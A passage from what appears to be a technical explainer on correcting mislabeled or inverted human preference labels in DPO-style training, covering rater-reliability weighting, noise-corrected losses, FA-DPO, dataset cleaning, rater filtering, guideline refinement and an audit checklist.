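Training then counts the label as w of a vote for the chosen reply and 1 − w of a vote for the rejected one. Each rater's new η is the average w of their labels. The method alternates between these steps as the language model learns.

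Return to the example in which A scores 2, B scores 1 and the rater chose B. The model gives B a 27% chance of being better, and the rater's record determines how much the label counts:

| Rater | η | Chance that the label is right | Push on B's score relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with some slips | 0.8 | 60% | +0.33 |
| Guesser | 0.5 | 27% | 0 |
| Mostly inverted | 0.2 | 8% | −0.18 |

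The guesser's label has no effect, which is correct because labels that contain no information should have a weight of zero. Replacing it with a 50/50 label would produce a push of +0.23 toward B, because a 50/50 label teaches the model that the two replies are equally good.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with DPO and three related training methods on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 points, and they also report gains on MultiPref. They prove that the method recovers each rater's true η if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In practice, the model learns those probabilities from the same raters, so the proof doesn't cover a pool in which most people misread the task. RE-PO also starts every η between 0.5 and 1, which favors the majority's direction.

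### A training loss for a known flip rate

Many datasets don't identify raters, but an older approach needs only the overall share of reversed labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each label has the same known chance ε of being reversed, and look for a loss that, averaged over these random reversals, equals the loss on the original labels.

Let d be the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's, and let ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary loss. If the true label has a gap of d, the developer records it correctly with probability 1 − ε and sees a gap of −d otherwise. The corrected loss L must therefore satisfy

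(1 − ε)L(d) + εL(−d) = ℓ(d).

The same must hold when the true label points the other way:

(1 − ε)L(−d) + εL(d) = ℓ(−d).

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The L(−d) terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ε)L(d) on the left, so

L(d) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

For example, with a true gap of 1 and an ε of 0.2, the ordinary loss on a correct label is 0.31. The corrected loss is −0.02 when the recorded label is correct and 1.65 when it is reversed, so its average is also 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31.

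The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 when ε is 0.2, to the push from every label, including the wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber reversed ones, so the extra push helps on average, but it doesn't shrink as the gap grows. A network that can memorize its training data could therefore keep widening the gaps indefinitely.

Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random in a task where a small model had to write positive movie reviews. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.99 when trained on clean labels. The corrected version scored 0.99 despite the reversed labels. Conservative DPO, an earlier method that softens every label by the same amount, scored 0.83. Learning with 40% of labels reversed takes about 25 times as much data as learning from clean labels, as in Suh and colleagues' theorem.

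This method doesn't use rater identity, and it can't repair errors that cluster. In the earlier medical example, inverted raters supplied 60% of the labels on a tenth of the data, so 6% of all labels were reversed. If P is the share of labels that favor the better reply, the corrected loss acts as though that share were

(P − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Correcting with an ε of 0.06 makes the reversal on medical pairs slightly worse. It lowers P from 0.424 to 0.414 and moves the learned gap from −0.31 to −0.35.

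A developer who knows the raters could give each one a separate ε. The formula works for any value except one half. For a fully inverted rater, ε is 1 and L(d) becomes ℓ(−d), the ordinary loss with the label reversed. For a guesser, ε is one half and the formula divides by zero, because a guesser's labels contain no information to recover.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) drops the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues, who proposed it in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the loss

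−log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)],

where ε now varies from pair to pair. A logistic regression predicts it from the replies' lengths, how predictable their text is and how the model currently scores them. When ε is above one half, training pushes against the recorded label. The method first trains the regression for a while, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

These are the results for Pythia-1B in the structured-flip experiment described earlier. Each cell gives accuracy on unreversed labels, then the win rate against the model before preference training:

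| Data | Labels reversed | DPO | Corrected DPO, fixed ε | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9%, 87.0% | 96.8%, 77.3% | 99.6%, 88.7% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6%, 26.9% | 56.8%, 54.1% | 98.8%, 78.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2%, 67.0% | 70.1%, 65.6% | 73.1%, 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9%, 64.4% | 47.7%, 57.8% | 70.8%, 69.8% |

With 40% of labels reversed, FA-DPO kept nearly all its accuracy, while the fixed correction was less accurate than ordinary DPO. The advantage held for larger models. With the same share of labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% accuracy on UltraFeedback using FA-DPO and 65.0% using DPO.

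The test favored FA-DPO because the flips came from a logistic formula built from the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, although the researchers gave it only the length features. Without added flips, its win rates were almost the same as DPO's, so the experiment doesn't show that FA-DPO finds many of the errors already in real data.

FA-DPO doesn't use rater identity either. It also has trouble with raters who judge by length, because its length features are the average length of the two replies and the size of the difference, which are the same whichever reply is longer. A rater who always picks the longer reply is wrong only when the shorter one is better, but FA-DPO has to use the same flip rate when the longer one is better. Adding the direction of the difference and a separate term for each rater would address both problems.

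Knowing who gave a label matters because a single label reveals little. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that even a developer who knew the true gap d between two replies, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether the label was reversed with probability at least

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

A sound rater would mislabel 12% of pairs with a gap of 2, and most real gaps are probably smaller. But 50 labels from one rater on pairs with a gap of 2 would almost certainly reveal full inversion, because a sound rater would get about 44 right and an inverted one about 6.

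Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives every label a weight from 1 (trusted) through ½ (ignored) to 0 (reversed), and lowers the weight only when the model strongly contradicts the label. In their language-model test, reversing 10–30% of the labels didn't lower the win rate. They also point out that FA-DPO is guaranteed to learn the right preferences only if its formula for label flips is correct.

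### Cleaning data pair by pair

Developers can also clean a dataset before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. Two asked a language model to judge each pair, six used reward models, and five used rules of thumb, such as keeping the prompts with the most complex requests. Most methods came in two versions, one that removed suspicious pairs and one that reversed their labels.

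They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and had a separate reward model score its replies. The table shows a selection of the average scores:

| Cleaning method | Anthropic's data | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Vote of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Vote of six reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
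| One language model as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| One language model as judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs on which most of the six reward models disagreed with the label scored best on all four datasets. It also helped in most tests with other base models and training methods. Among methods tested in both versions, removing pairs beat reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons.

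Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs the vote had flagged to see why reversal did so badly. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. Both replies tended to be generic or made up, so neither order was worth learning. In addition, some of the flagged labels were correct.

This result isn't evidence against reversing an inverted rater's labels, because none of the 13 methods used information about who gave each label. Each method therefore mixed inverted labels with bad prompts, close calls and honest disagreement. The scores may also favor the winning method, since one reward model graded the results of a vote by six others. If all seven are biased toward long replies, the vote will discard correct labels that favor short ones, and the grading won't reveal the error.

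An earlier study, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), found that reversing labels helped. The researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and, for each pair of replies, averaged how much higher the models scored the chosen reply than the rejected one. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice.

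GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels in the group with the lowest average gaps, compared with 96% in the group with the highest. A reward model trained only on the lowest fifth did worse than chance. When Wang and colleagues reversed those labels, a model trained on them did about as well as one trained on ordinary data. A language model trained after such reversals gave better answers to harmful prompts than the ordinary version in 66 of 100 comparisons and worse ones in 10. On helpful prompts, each version won 20 comparisons. Replacing the labels with probabilities based on the average gap worked slightly better, with 69 wins and 7 losses on harmful prompts and 24 wins and 16 losses on helpful ones.

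Yeh and Li tested a similar method on Anthropic's data with eight reward models, and reversing labels lowered the average score from 6.00 to 5.25. The two studies used different base models and training methods, so it is unclear why their results differ. Both methods depend on reward models that learned from the suspect labels. If inverted raters supplied most of the medical labels, the models would flag the correct labels, and the methods would reverse them.

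### Filters that remove dissenters

Removing whole raters risks excluding people who merely disagree. In the study of known spammers described earlier, Fleisig and colleagues ranked raters by three common measures and removed the lowest-ranked. The measures were MACE's trust score, average agreement with other raters, and CrowdTruth, which also measures agreement but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items.

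On the AI safety ratings, MACE and average agreement worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. On the survey of crowdworkers, no measure classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Under every measure, removing more than 5% moved the average answers away from the genuine raters' answers. The filters mostly discarded people with minority opinions, and CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest.

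Tests with artificial spammers help explain the failure. All three measures found spammers who answered at random, but mostly missed those who always gave the most common answer and so agreed with other people fairly often without reading anything. Only MACE found these spammers, and only in the safety data.

The study didn't label any misreaders, so a developer can't use its 5% limit to decide how many of them to remove. An inverted rater should rank near the bottom by average agreement, so even a cautious filter might catch them, but it would delete 2,000 labels that the developer could have reversed. A wrong-criterion rater is more likely to rank among the dissenters, so a stricter filter would remove the dissenters along with that rater.

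A better use of such a ranking is therefore to decide whom to test. In a pool of 200 raters, the lowest 5% is ten people. Giving all ten the $200 test would cost $2,000, the same as relabeling one person's work. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend using test questions and recording how long people spend on the task.

### Choosing which items to judge again

Developers who pay for new judgments often send only disputed items for review. *Beyond the Keyword* shows how much this can miss. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two people sorted 1,000 Arabic social media posts about anxiety into categories, and the researchers then checked every post against the guidelines:

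| First two labels | Posts | Outcome of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 489 | First annotator right on 164, second on 245, neither on 80 |
| Agreed | 511 | Changed 120 labels (23.5%) |

Reviewing only the disputed posts would have left those 120 labels unchanged. Some of the changes may reflect a new interpretation of the categories rather than annotation errors. But raters who share a misreading will agree with each other, so a developer should also review a random sample of the items on which raters agreed, or all items of the kind that raters misread.

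Asking the same people to recheck their answers is cheaper, but like other repeat checks, it mostly catches slips. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators revised their own answers in a second pass, and on one task their agreement rose from 0.685 to 0.731, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Finding the unclear sentence

When agreement is low, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends retraining the raters or, preferably, rewriting the guidelines. Disagreements can help the developer find the sentence that causes the trouble. For *What About Emotions?* (2025), a study of emotions in app reviews, researchers made a table for each pair of annotators showing which labels they confused. After each batch, they met to discuss the recurring patterns and then revised the guidelines.

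The next step is to decide whether the guidelines already settle a disputed item. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, describe a workflow by Bragg and Weld that sets aside items with low agreement. Items that the guidelines settle become training examples, and the developer uses the rest to rewrite the guidelines.

In Pradhan and colleagues' three-stage workflow, workers look for unclear cases before labeling starts. They read the draft instructions, search the internet for examples that the instructions don't settle, and briefly describe each one. The developer labels some of these examples, and the workflow then adds the labeled examples to the instructions for the people who do the actual labeling.

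In the main example, the question was "Is there a dog in this image?" Workers found pictures of toy dogs, dog statues and the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. One submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with the description "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the phrase also means a small breed. Some workers misread the search task and sent in optical illusions and other generally ambiguous pictures, so the researchers had to clarify their instructions.

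They then measured how often workers gave the answer that the developer wanted, with nine workers for each version of the instructions. In the second column, the developer wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs. In the third, the question was about toy dogs, and the developer meant small breeds:

| Added to the instructions | Dogs only | Dogs, wolves and foxes | Toy dogs, meaning small breeds |
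|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.6% | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| Random examples | 83.0% | 66.4% | 78.7% |
| Pictures of unclear cases | 88.0% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| Descriptions of unclear cases | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Examples of unclear cases helped more than random ones, and short descriptions worked better than pictures. Workers also applied the examples to related cases. After they learned that a robot dog didn't count, their accuracy in rejecting stuffed toys, which the instructions never mentioned, rose from 22% to 100% with either the pictures or the descriptions.

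The experiment also includes a clear case of workers sharing a misreading. When the developer wanted wolves and foxes included and gave only random examples, workers were right on 98.6% of the clear images but only 41.7% of the ambiguous ones, where the majority of nine workers was wrong.

Other projects measured agreement between annotators instead of accuracy. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), annotators sorted weak criticisms in reviews of scientific papers. Agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.52 over three rounds as the researchers added categories, fuller descriptions and worked examples, and a repeat of the three rounds gave a similar rise. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) looked for arguments with unstated premises, and agreement rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three sets of items. The largest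 increase followed a clearer rule about which content counted as controversial.

Practice may explain part of these gains, and higher agreement could also mean everyone had learned the same wrong rule. New guidelines also don't fix inattention. The enthymeme researchers dropped one annotator whose work tended to get worse toward the end of each set, which suggests fatigue more than a stable misunderstanding.

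A pilot can find many problems before they get into the data. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used a pilot of about 50 items and a question-and-answer session to find missing rules before formal labeling began. They treated the remaining disagreements as real differences, partly because all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items, though that figure can't rule out a shared misreading.

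The evidence on giving raters feedback while they work is mixed. OpenAI's closer contact with its labelers in 2020 coincided with better agreement, but several other things changed too. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study by Drapeau and others in which workers saw an argument for the opposite answer and could change their own. Accuracy generally improved, but spending the same money on more labels improved it further. More labels may not be the better use of the money when raters share a misreading.

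### The order of an audit

An audit should begin with the checks that the others depend on, and leave expensive work until the cause is clear:

1. **Read the instructions and the rating form.** Decide which answers they allow, and note when either one changed.
2. **Check the whole pool.** Have an independent expert label about 100 random items without seeing the raters' answers. If the majority is often wrong on clear items, comparing raters with one another will flag the wrong people.
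3. **Compare the raters.** For each one, calculate how often they click each side and how often they agree with the others, then break the agreement down by kind of item and by date. If raters share few items, compare their choices with a reward model trained on other people's labels.
4. **Test the raters who stand out.** Give them diagnostic gold questions, and ask them to explain the task in their own words.
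5. **Correct the instructions.** Do this before buying new labels, and try the new wording on a small group first.
6. **Repair the old labels.** Choose the repair for each rater by diagnosis, and keep the original labels in case the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.
7. **Retrain the reward model and test it on the expert's labels.** Don't rely on held-out labels from the same raters.
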